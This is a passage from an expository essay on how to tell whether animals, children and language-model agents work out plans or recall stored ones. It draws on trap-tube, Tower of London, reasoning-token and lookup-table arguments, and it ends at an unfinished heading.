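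The same argument applies to inference and retrieval. Earlier calculations assumed that an agent that infers passes a good test 90% of the time and one that retrieves passes 5% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of inference from 50% to 95%. If training on lookalikes would let the retrieving agent pass 60% of the time, and there is an even chance that the developer did such training, that agent's overall chance of passing is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%. The same score on the same game then raises the probability of inference only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.325), or about 73%.

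People bring experience to these games too. The designers limited the games to ideas that they believe all people share, and kept only those that at least some people could finish. This makes the human baseline a good measure of what people can do when they first play a game, but it also selects games that suit human expectations. A model with different expectations might need to explore the same game more without being worse at planning.

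Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about a model's experience by using models with published training data, or by designing games after a model's training has ended. Those new games can't be in the training data, though many similar ones may be. A researcher could also apply the foundation's comparison of program lengths to a new game and the public games a developer is known to have seen, and give more weight to success in games whose solutions share little with the old ones.

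## Are means that fail, or would fail, rejected?

An agent that works out its plans should also notice when a means won't work. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each want to get through a locked door. Ann tries her key several times and gives up when it doesn't work. Ben sees that his key is too big for the lock and doesn't try it. Cara looks through the window, sees a brick wall right behind the door, and stops looking for a key because she recognizes that no available means would work.

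Ann's behavior is weak evidence of means-end inference, because anything that learns from results will eventually do the same. Ben's behavior is stronger evidence, because he rejected the key without having seen it fail.

### Giving up after a failure

Even a model-free learner gives up a means that keeps failing. Suppose it values pressing a lever at 1 and pulling a chain at 0.3, and after each action it moves that action's value halfway toward the reward received. After two presses without food, the value of pressing is 0.25, so the learner switches to the chain without representing what either action does.

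The agent's next action is more informative. Someone who finds that a 20-centimeter stick is too short to reach a banana has no reason to try a 15-centimeter one, but a learner with a separate stored value for each stick would try it. If the banana moves closer, a person who knows why the 20-centimeter stick failed will pick it up again at once, while the learner's value for that stick will stay low until it happens to try the stick again.

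### The trap tube

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli tested whether monkeys reject a means that would fail before trying it. Four capuchins had already learned to push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole with a small trap underneath. Pushing from one end got the food out, and pushing from the other made it fall into the trap. A monkey that foresaw this would avoid the wrong end.

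Each monkey had 140 trials. Three did no better than chance, so they had not even learned from their failures. The fourth learned to avoid the trap, but kept avoiding it after the researchers turned the tube over, which put the trap on top, where it could not catch anything. This monkey could have been following a rule of thumb, such as putting the stick into the end farther from the food. That rule works whenever the trap is in the middle and requires no knowledge of what a trap does.

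Researchers have since tested other animals with the inverted tube, and some kept avoiding the harmless trap while others stopped. But the food comes out whichever end the animal chooses, so an animal that understood the trap might still keep to its usual end. The control therefore gives stronger grounds for doubting that a success came from understanding than for concluding that the animal did not understand.

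A control in which following the rule of thumb loses the food would be more decisive. Suppose the tube is 60 centimeters long, with the food 20 centimeters from the left end and the trap 10 centimeters from the same end. An animal following the rule would push from the right end, which is farther from the food, and drive the food left into the trap. To get the food, it would have to push from the left end.

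Young children find the trap tube hard too. In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not they mattered, and only five- and six-year-olds mastered the task. Two of six young chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, again without showing that they understood it. Failing this task is therefore poor evidence that an individual can't reject any means in advance.

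### Pulling a cloth to get a toy

Infants face a simpler version of the problem when a toy is out of reach on a cloth they can pull. Pulling is useless if the toy is beside the cloth. An infant who has learned only that pulling cloths brings toys should pull in both cases.

In Willatts's *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984), nine-month-olds ignored the cloth or other support when the toy was not on it. When one support held a new toy and another held a familiar one, they chose the support with the new toy, while six-month-olds chose at random. Jean Piaget had claimed that infants of about nine months do not yet understand support.

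But an infant could also have learned a habit of pulling a cloth when a toy is on it, and would then have no reason to pull when the toy is somewhere else. *Means-end problem solving in infancy* (2019) followed 23 infants from 6 to 24 months and compared pulling a towel with rotating a turntable to bring an object closer. Infants first did this intentionally at 6.9 months with the towel and at 10.8 months with the turntable. Both tasks involve the same idea of support, so the gap suggests that infants learn much of this skill one action at a time, though turning may also be physically harder than pulling.

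A stricter test would place the toy on the far half of a cloth cut in two. The setup would look like all the earlier successful trials, but pulling the near half would not move the toy. An infant who rejected the cloth on the first such trial would be responding to the connection between cloth and toy, unless the infant had already encountered torn cloths.

### Language models when a tool fails

Language-model agents often have to revise a plan when something unexpected happens. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks that required a series of software tools, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result. They made tools fail at chosen points, either temporarily or permanently. Some failures came with an error message, while in silent failures the tool returned a correctly formatted result that made no sense, such as a negative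 number of items in stock.

A model recovered if it tried again after a temporary failure, or found another way after a permanent one. If there was no other way, the correct response was to stop. These were the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the models that tools might fail:

| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent error | 28% | 18% |

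The 81% is the weakest evidence of planning, because an agent that retries everything would recover from all of these failures. To recover from a permanent failure, the agent must find a different means or recognize that there is none. To catch a silent error, it must have some idea of what the tool should return, which is part of an action model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when nothing failed, but only 7% when there was a silent temporary error. The warning raised the 7% to 43%, so the model evidently could detect many of these errors but did not look for them by default. The warning also told the models to check whether results were reasonable, which is a good part of the solution.

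Repeating a failed action is the clearest sign that an agent has not revised its plan. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), models answered questions by calling a search tool that often missed the evidence they needed. Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 66.9% of the tasks when it chose one action at a time, but in only 13.9% when it wrote a whole plan and revised it only after a failure. Other models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The researchers suggest that writing out all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its strategy instead of its last action. If so, frequent repetition is better evidence of how the agent was set up than of whether the model can revise a plan.

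Models can also get stuck alternating between failing actions. In *ViPlan* (2025), which tests planning from images, one model alternated between two impossible actions until the task ended. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) studies loops by starting an agent partway through a task, with a history of repeating a failing action. Some agents continue the loop, others mention the repetition in their reasoning and try something else, and a few try something else without mentioning it. In those few cases, the change could be due to chance, since a model's choices vary between runs.

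### The falling tower

Giving up is not always the right response to failure. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or quit. The researchers treated rebuilding as a sign of goal-directedness, which they define as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve its goal. Among the eight models they tested in spring 2025, those that built higher towers on average also tended to be more goal-directed on other tasks, except for the Gemini models.

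A model might rebuild a fallen tower because it is still pursuing the goal of building it, or because it is continuing a pattern in its own earlier text. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem for another of their tests, in which a model could measure a block's height any number of times. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, as weaker models sometimes did in this test, so a large number of measurements may not reflect deliberate effort. The concern is smaller for the falling tower, since rebuilding takes a sequence of different actions, but the model could still copy that whole sequence from the text before the collapse.

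A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling the model why the tower collapsed. Rebuilding makes sense if a gust of wind knocked the tower over, but not if the table gives way under more than eight blocks. A model that copies its earlier actions would rebuild in both cases.

### Rejecting an action before trying it

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) includes a test in which an agent acted step by step. The run ended as soon as the agent attempted an action whose preconditions did not hold, so it could not learn from failed actions. The agent could check the current state at any time, and its instructions advised it to do so when unsure.

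The agents used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both. About two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action, and they checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. When the same models wrote complete plans without acting, 46–64% of the plans included an impossible action, depending on the prompt.

The researchers also added a critic, a second call to the same model that approved or rejected each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. The critic did reject actions, but each rejection used up some of the agent's limited calls, so 15% of runs ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without it. The critic probably failed partly because it had the same information as the agent and could not check the state.

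These are older models that don't reason at length before answering. Newer models do check possible moves, but they may not keep track of what they found. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), models planned routes through small grid worlds. The paper suggests that they checked whether routes were blocked but kept no record of the ones they had ruled out. The researchers base this mainly on one response that they read in full, and they did not test the explanation. If it is right, the models can reject a means and then propose it again a few lines later.

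### Problems with no plan

Recognizing that a problem has no solution takes more than failing to find one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, each made by slightly changing a solvable one. For example, they removed the only truck in the city where a package had to arrive, or asked for a tower in which A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. They explained in the prompt how to declare a task unsolvable.

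The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs, or 9%. When they wrote complete plans, they recognized it in 13 of 24 attempts at one task but in only 9 of 216 attempts, about 4%, at the other nine. In that one task, a robot's two grippers are neither free nor holding a ball. The robot can never pick up a ball, and an agent can see this as soon as it checks what picking one up requires. In the other tasks, the agent usually has to follow a promising plan for several steps before it reaches the obstacle.

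The models called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 runs, so they were not simply calling strange problems impossible. They may have been biased against calling anything impossible, since nearly every published puzzle has a solution. But they also broke the rules in about half of their plans for solvable tasks, and an agent that overlooks preconditions will often overlook the one that makes a task impossible.

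Models that reason at length do better, though o1-preview still recognized only 27% of unsolvable block problems. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tested newer models on everyday requests in Bangla, such as choosing purchases within a budget or booking appointments. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy at making plans fell from 96% on easy requests to 69% on hard ones, but its ability to detect impossible requests changed much less. If it detected them by trying to plan and running out of options, both abilities should have declined similarly. It may instead have looked for a single obvious conflict, such as a budget below the price of the cheapest item. Writing a complete plan also leaves more room for error than choosing a label, and models in this test did better when they only had to choose a label.

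### An agent with many stored failures

A language model has far more examples of failure to draw on than a capuchin that has lost food in the trap many times, because people write a great deal about what went wrong. Developers can add more. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes training on unsolvable problems that raised a model's detection of them from 36.0% to 47.3% on one set of logic puzzles.

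An agent with such a store can reject many bad means without inference. It knows not to put metal in a microwave and to try a different tool after a "not found" error. But it will probably go wrong when a means resembles past successes but fails for a new reason, or resembles past failures but now works, as with the inverted trap.

Suppose an agent has to send packages from Paris to London by truck or van. The truck weighs 4 tonnes and the van 3. The truck is faster, so it is the right choice whenever it can get through, and the agent has always used it. One day a notice says that the gate on the only road opens only for vehicles whose total weight in tonnes is an even number. A store of plans is unlikely to include a failure for this reason.

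| Package | Notice | Right choice | Agent that always uses the truck | Agent that avoids the truck after any warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | No | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| 2 tonnes | Yes | Truck | Truck | Van |
| 1 tonne | Yes | Van | Truck | Van |

Each agent that follows a fixed rule makes one mistake. An agent that chose at random after the notice would get both of the last two rows right a quarter of the time, so a researcher would need several pairs with different invented reasons. Removing the van tests whether the agent recognizes an impossible task, because the 1-tonne package then can't reach London but the 2-tonne package still can.

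The researcher could also give the notice after the agent has loaded the 1-tonne package into the truck. An agent that moves the package to the van before setting off has rejected the truck in advance. One that drives to the gate, finds that it stays shut and returns for the van has only responded to a failure.

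## Does effort that grows with difficulty show that a plan is being worked out?

An agent that rejects the truck before setting off has to add the package's weight to the truck's and compare the total with the notice. A plan with more such steps should take more work, but an agent that remembers the answer skips that work. Researchers therefore also study how much processing a plan takes. A processing-cost signature is a pattern in time, tokens or errors across problems that should differ depending on whether the agent computes the plan or recalls it. If the agent computes the plan, these measures should rise as a problem requires a deeper search, while if it recalls the plan, they should depend on how familiar the problem is.

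### Counting through the alphabet

Logan (1988) proposed in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that people begin a new task with a slow general method and store a new record in memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they start the method and the retrieval of the stored records at the same time, and give whichever answer arrives first.

More records make a quick retrieval more likely. Suppose a record takes between 0 and 3 seconds to come to mind, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest record then arrives after 1.5 seconds on average if there is one, 0.5 seconds if there are five, and 0.25 seconds if there are eleven. The theory predicts that response time falls with practice as

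time = *a* + *b* × *N*^(−*c*),

where *N* is the number of times the person has met the problem, *a* is the fastest possible time, and *b* and *c* describe how much there is to learn and how quickly the person learns it.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which people check statements such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the letters, so to check E + 5 = K they count F, G, H, I, J and answer "false". Each counted letter typically adds 400–500 milliseconds, so adding 5 takes well over a second longer than adding 2.

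His participants practiced with half of the alphabet for 12 sessions and saw each of 80 problems 72 times. The fitted curve for true statements that add 2 falls from about 2.4 seconds on the first presentation to 0.9 on the last. By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2. In a thirteenth session, the same people worked with the other half of the alphabet, and each counted letter again added about 400 milliseconds. They had evidently memorized the answers, because if practice had made them faster at counting, they would have counted faster through the new letters too.

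Improvement on problems that added 5 departed from the smooth curve, suddenly speeding up after about 24 presentations. Several people said they had memorized these problems on purpose because they were the hardest. Logan, who took part in a trial run, remembered G + 5 = L by his own name, Gordon Logan. Difficulty can thus encourage recall, so people may stop computing the hardest problems first.

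People don't need long practice to reach this point. Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, found that people who learned six facts by rote in one session answered as automatically as others did after 12 sessions. Rickard disputes the idea that calculation and recall race each other. In his experiments, people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to a problem, and he argues that they use only one strategy at a time. On either account, extra steps no longer add time once recall takes over.

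A small increase in time per step is harder to interpret. When adults add two small numbers, their response times rise by only about 20 milliseconds per unit. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the view that adults count very fast. The traditional view is that adults usually remember the sum but occasionally fail and have to count. If counting takes 400 milliseconds per step and people count on 5% of trials, the average rises by 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds per step. Both views fit the same average, so a researcher would have to look at single trials, where fast counting should slow every trial slightly and failed recall should slow a few trials a lot.

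### Planning times in the Tower of London

Alphabet arithmetic involves counting but no choice of actions. In the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to study planning, three colored balls sit on three pegs that hold up to three, two and one balls. The player moves one ball at a time to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. There are 36 arrangements, so pairing each start with each target gives 1,296 problems, and the hardest need eight moves.

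Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville (2009), in *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test*, compared people's times with the amount of work search programs do. The numbers below are the average counts of positions and moves that a program examines. A program that uses a lookup table pairing every problem with its solution needs one step, however long the solution is.

| Method | 2 moves | 5 moves | 8 moves |
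|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search that remembers every position it has examined | 17 | 56 | 90 |
| Search that remembers only its current path | 10 | 311 | 10,010 |

People are far slower than computers, so the researchers compared the shapes of these curves with the way people's times grew. The times of 35 older adults on problems of up to five moves grew exponentially, like those of the search with little memory. Thirty young adults showed the same pattern up to five moves, but their times did not rise significantly between five and eight moves. The search with little memory needs 32 times as much work at eight moves as at five.

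Although a lookup table would produce a flat curve, the participants can't have had one, because none had seen the puzzle before and each attempted only 35 of the 1,296 problems. Fimbel and colleagues think the participants developed more efficient strategies during the test. The problems always came in order of increasing difficulty, so people had the most practice when they reached the hardest ones. The averages also leave out failed attempts, which could hide some of the effort the hardest problems required.

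Practice speeds up planning on new problems as well as recall of old ones. In Ouellet (2004), *Acquiring a Cognitive Skill With a New Repeating Version of the Tower*, 36 volunteers solved computerized Tower of London problems. For some of them, a sequence of three problems repeated without their knowledge. Both groups improved, and the repeated sequence showed a separate learning effect.

The number of moves is a crude measure of how much planning a problem needs. In *Planning and Problem solving Using the Five disc Tower of London Task*, Ward and Allport (1997) found that people took longer to prepare a solution, and made more errors, when it contained more groups of subgoal moves. A subgoal move is one that the solution needs although it doesn't put a disc in its final place, such as moving one disc off another to free the lower one. A long solution without subgoal moves may therefore need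 less planning than a short one with them.

### Depth and familiarity together

Since depth and familiarity both affect cost, a researcher should vary them separately. This gives four groups of problems, and three sorts of agent would differ as follows:

| Problem | Always infers | Only recalls | Recalls if it can, otherwise infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, familiar | Low cost | Low cost | Low cost |
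| Deep, familiar | High cost | Low cost | Low cost |
| Shallow, unfamiliar | Low cost | High cost or failure | Low cost |
| Deep, unfamiliar | High cost | High cost or failure | High cost |

The useful quantity is the extra cost of depth, which the researcher calculates separately for familiar and unfamiliar problems:

extra cost of depth = cost of deep problems − cost of shallow problems.

If the agent always infers, its effort grows with difficulty on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. If it only recalls, its effort barely grows on either. If it infers only when it can't recall, its effort barely grows on familiar problems but does grow on unfamiliar ones. Logan's participants fit this last pattern. After practice, adding 5 to a letter instead of 2 took them almost no extra time with the letters they had practiced, and about 1,200 milliseconds more with the others, or 400 for each extra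 unit added.

The results would be ambiguous with only two of the four groups. A researcher who tested only the practiced letters would have concluded that these people couldn't count through the alphabet, and one who tested only the unpracticed letters would have missed that they often didn't need to count.

The table assumes that the agent keeps trying. An agent that gives up immediately on a deep problem spends little effort, so the researcher has to record errors as well as effort.

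### Where a language model can spend effort

A language model's response time depends partly on the computers it runs on, so researchers look for other signs of effort. A model can do more or less work in two places.

A language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does one round of computation on the results of the layer before. The pass goes through the same layers for an easy question as for a hard one, so extra difficulty can't make it longer and can show up only as errors.

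Suppose a prompt lists links such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C" in random order, and asks where someone starting at A will be after 20 links. If each layer can follow only one link, a network with 12 layers can't follow all 20 in one pass. It might do better by combining links in pairs, so that one round produces two-link jumps, the next four-link jumps, and the fifth 32-link jumps. Many problems have no known shortcut of this kind, and planning problems can be among the hardest. Once a problem requires enough steps, a model that answers immediately must therefore either rely on something it learned earlier or fail.

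The other place is the reasoning tokens the model generates before it answers. Each token takes another pass, which can read what the earlier passes wrote. The model can write down that two links lead from A to C and continue from there, so a longer text lets it take more steps in sequence.

If a model immediately gives the right answer, with no reasoning text, to a problem that needs far more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, it must already have had part of the solution. But it is hard to establish how many steps a problem needs, since the model may use a shortcut that the researcher doesn't know about.

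### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens are easy to count, and some evidence suggests that the counts track difficulty. Andrea de Varda and colleagues report in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that reasoning models tend to generate more tokens on problems that take people longer. This held both among problems within a task and between tasks.

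The agreement makes token counts a reasonable measure of how demanding a problem is, but it is weaker evidence of why the problem is demanding. People also take longer to recite a long poem than a short one. If a model and a person both applied a remembered procedure, both would take longer on problems that needed more steps.

Replacing the names in a planning problem with random strings makes it less familiar but no deeper, because the search doesn't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on these renamed problems, and Corrêa and colleagues report that it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Its success rate fell only slightly, but the extra effort suggests that the ordinary names had made the problems less work for the model.

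As with success rates, the names could have helped either recall or inference. Random strings also usually take more tokens to write than words such as "truck", so part of the increase may come from spelling. Comparing the number of steps the model considered would avoid this problem. Where the model reached the limit, the token count is only a lower bound on what it would have used.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

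In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and stacking blocks.

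The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but on the hardest puzzles their accuracy collapsed and they used fewer tokens, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. The researchers concluded that the models had a basic difficulty with complex problems.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search, however. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Yet a simple routine gives every move: the player moves the smallest disc on every other turn, always around the pegs in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. An agent that follows this routine from memory does no planning, but the number of tokens it needs still roughly doubles with each added disc.

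Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the internet. If so, the model did better on a long, familiar problem than on a short, unfamiliar one, as an agent that relies on recall would.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made three objections. Models sometimes stopped listing moves because the list would be too long, and said so. Some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, but the researchers counted the models' answers to them as failures. And models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs when Lawsen asked them for a program that would print the solution, rather than asking them to list all 32,767 moves.

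The third objection is the weakest here, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory. Output length explains failure on the largest versions, but not failures with eight discs, which need only 255 moves. If a move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 6,400 moves, enough for 12 discs but not for 13.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the work in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in stages to make length less of an obstacle, and models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when they left out the impossible river puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. The test therefore largely caused the collapse on the river puzzle, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi partly reflected a real limit in the models.

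The drop in tokens on the hardest puzzles is evidence against a systematic search, which would continue until it found a solution, exhausted the possibilities or ran out of resources. But a model might also stop early because it recognizes that it can't finish a long list in the space available, which would take some foresight. These models are from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

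### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

The number of tokens a model produces doesn't show what it uses them for. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the text of models' reasoning about a two-player game. Players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess, and because psychologists had already studied how people plan in it.

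Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games in a tournament, counting the same model at two effort settings as two. The companies behind 13 of them provide only summaries of the reasoning or none, so the detailed analysis covers 9,696 reasoning texts from the other 14. GPT-5 turned each text into a search tree, a diagram of the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. For 140 of the texts, a person also made a tree, which matched GPT-5's in greatest depth 98.6% of the time and in full 75% of the time.

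Models that considered more moves won more often. Raising the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from medium to high made it write larger trees and win more. But the gain came with breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Among models of equal breadth, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to the win rate.

The models also did not look far ahead. Their trees had an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with stronger players looking further. The comparison is approximate because researchers inferred people's depth by fitting a model to their moves, while the language models' depth comes from the text they wrote.

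The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. Suppose a model considers moves X and Y. A formula that counts threats such as three in a row scores the position after X at 5 and the position after Y at 3. The model has also written out the opponent's replies, and the worst of these leaves it at −4 after X and 1 after Y. A player that uses its lookahead should choose Y. A myopic player, one that looks only at the position right after its own move, should choose X. One formula covers both:

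value = (1 − *γ*) × score after the move + *γ* × score after the worst reply.

When *γ* is 0, the player is myopic, and when it is 1, the player relies entirely on the replies. In this example, the player switches from X to Y once *γ* exceeds about 0.29.

For each of the 13 models with enough data, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the rule that used the whole tree. Where the two rules disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting *γ* was close to 0 for every model. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula to check that the original one hadn't caused this. The myopic rule still predicted better for every model, and *γ* was 0 for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort may have given its lookahead some weight.

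Good predictions don't prove that the text influenced the choice, so the researchers removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. The table shows the share of turns on which the move changed.

| Removed from the reasoning text | Moves that changed (three models) |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
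| Instead, everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move except paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The text influenced the choice, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. But the shallow paragraphs were nearly enough to restore the original move, and paragraphs about the opponent's replies added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but do not act on it.

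The removal experiment may overstate this. Suppose a model works through several replies and then writes, in a separate paragraph, that X "looks strong". That paragraph counts as shallow because it mentions only a first move, but it may record the result of the lookahead. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its lookahead once it has written the verdict, but the lookahead may still have shaped the verdict.

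The prediction analysis doesn't have this problem, but its trees are sparse. In the 140 texts that a person transcribed, the models named 800 first moves and only 186 replies, so most first moves had no reply. The rule that uses the whole tree then has to compare the position after one move with the position after another move and a reply, which would be unreliable for any player. A model might sensibly give little weight to such a tree. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that distant predictions may be too uncertain to trust.

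Even the myopic player predicts the position after each candidate move and compares the results, which is means-end inference one step deep rather than simple recall. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the models were retrieving moves. It does show that long reasoning and a tree several plies deep are poor evidence that the agent planned that far. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers only one game.

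### When more effort doesn't mean more inference

Effort that grows with the length of a plan is weak evidence of inference, because repeated recall also takes more effort as plans get longer. GPT-5 produced a plan of 1,729 steps for one of the elevator problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test. A model could write such a plan by repeating a recalled routine for fetching one passenger at a time, and its token use would grow with the number of passengers without any further search. The shape of the growth may not distinguish recall from search either. In the Tower of London, the effort of a search that records the positions it has examined also grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves.

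Developers can control how much a model writes by capping its reasoning, offering low- and high-effort settings, or training it to be brief. Chen and colleagues also point out that models face little pressure to keep their reasoning short, so text that doesn't affect the decision can persist. Token counts are therefore a poor way to tell which of two models plans more. Comparing the same model at the same setting on different problems is safer, although a cap will still hide how much reasoning the hardest ones need.

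A researcher can remove the effect of plan length by comparing two problems with the same best plan. For example, the usual goal is A on B and B on C. If C starts on B with A beside them, the best plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The same three moves are best if C starts on A with B beside them. In the first problem, an agent can achieve B on C and then A on B without undoing anything. In the second, which is the original puzzle, the two halves of the goal interfere with each other.

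An agent that recalls the three moves should spend about the same effort on both problems. An agent that works the plan out will probably spend more on the second, because it has to find the interaction. These problems are too well known to use as they are, so the researcher would need pairs of larger problems with unfamiliar rules, and familiar pairs for comparison. Token counts vary between attempts, so the researcher would also need many attempts at each pair.

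## Could a large enough store of plans pass every behavioral test?

The tests in the earlier sections detect retrieval when the agent has no stored plan for the new goal, the altered rule or the unfamiliar game. An agent whose store covered all of these would pass. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such a store would mean for behavioral tests, usually using conversation rather than planning as the example.

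### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. One view holds that a machine is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of typed remarks. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against this view with an imaginary machine:

1. A test has a limited length, say an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
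2. In some of these conversations, one party always replies sensibly. A large team could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It does the same after each later remark, using the whole conversation up to that point.
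4. The machine therefore replies sensibly whatever the judge types.
5. But it only matches text against a list, and Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliant moves are not evidence of the player's own ability.

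Block claims only that looking up replies in a list is not enough for intelligence. He doesn't claim that all intelligent beings must think as people do, and he admits that he can't say much about what intelligence requires.

He also argues that the machine need not be limited to typing. Senses have limited precision, so a robot could receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, and its makers could in principle list a response to each sequence of inputs.

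### The same machine for planning

Suppose a planning test states each problem, including its rules, in at most 2,000 characters. The number of possible problems is then finite, so someone could run a reliable planning program on every one and store the plan, or the answer that no plan exists. A machine with this store would respond correctly to changed goals, altered rules, renamed actions and impossible tasks, because the store would already contain an entry for each.

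A large enough store of plans could also imitate the response times of an agent that searches. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Block's machine would have to store the timing of each reply, because an instant answer to a hard division problem would give it away. A store of plans could likewise include longer delays for deeper problems.

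Whether Block's machine lacks intelligence is a matter of judgment, but the planning machine is built to retrieve its plans. The program that filled the store inferred those plans, and the machine only looks them up.

McDermott doubts that the line between a thinking program and a lookup table is so clear. He notes that a compiler, which translates programs into a form that runs faster, may replace a repeated step with several copies of it. If a program simulates a person's thinking and runs for only an hour, a long series of such changes could turn it into a lookup table without altering its behavior at any stage. He sees no plausible point at which the program would lose the mental states it began with.

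For planning, the change is easier to locate. Suppose a program solves block puzzles by search. If a programmer writes out its repeated steps one by one, the program still checks that a block is clear before considering a move. If the programmer replaces the whole calculation with its stored result, the program no longer makes that check, and a move's requirements and effects no longer influence its choice. These two versions are different, though the change between them is gradual because some intermediate versions would make some of the checks.

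### Does the machine give itself away?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), argues that Block is wrong to attribute the machine's lack of intelligence to its internal processes. In his view, the machine's linguistic behavior shows this lack, and its internal processes are irrelevant. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviorism.

The machine's behavior could reveal in several ways that it relies on a list. It has no replies for conversation past the hour, and none that reflect events after the team finished the list. If it stores only one reply to each remark, judges who compare notes may find that it gave them all identical replies. Block answers the first two points by proposing a longer list and regular updates. The team could also add variety by storing several replies to each remark.

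For any test of fixed length, some possible store of plans would pass. But a tester can make any particular store fail by going beyond its last entry. For example, a store of plans for up to ten blocks fails when the tester adds an eleventh.

A sudden drop from near-perfect scores to zero at a certain problem size is a possible sign of a table of stored plans, since an agent that worked out its ten-block plans should manage at least some eleven-block ones. But a limit on answer length can cause the same drop, as it partly did in the Tower of Hanoi experiments. Testing larger problems also can't reveal that an agent is following a general procedure, because the procedure works at any size.

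### Could the store exist?

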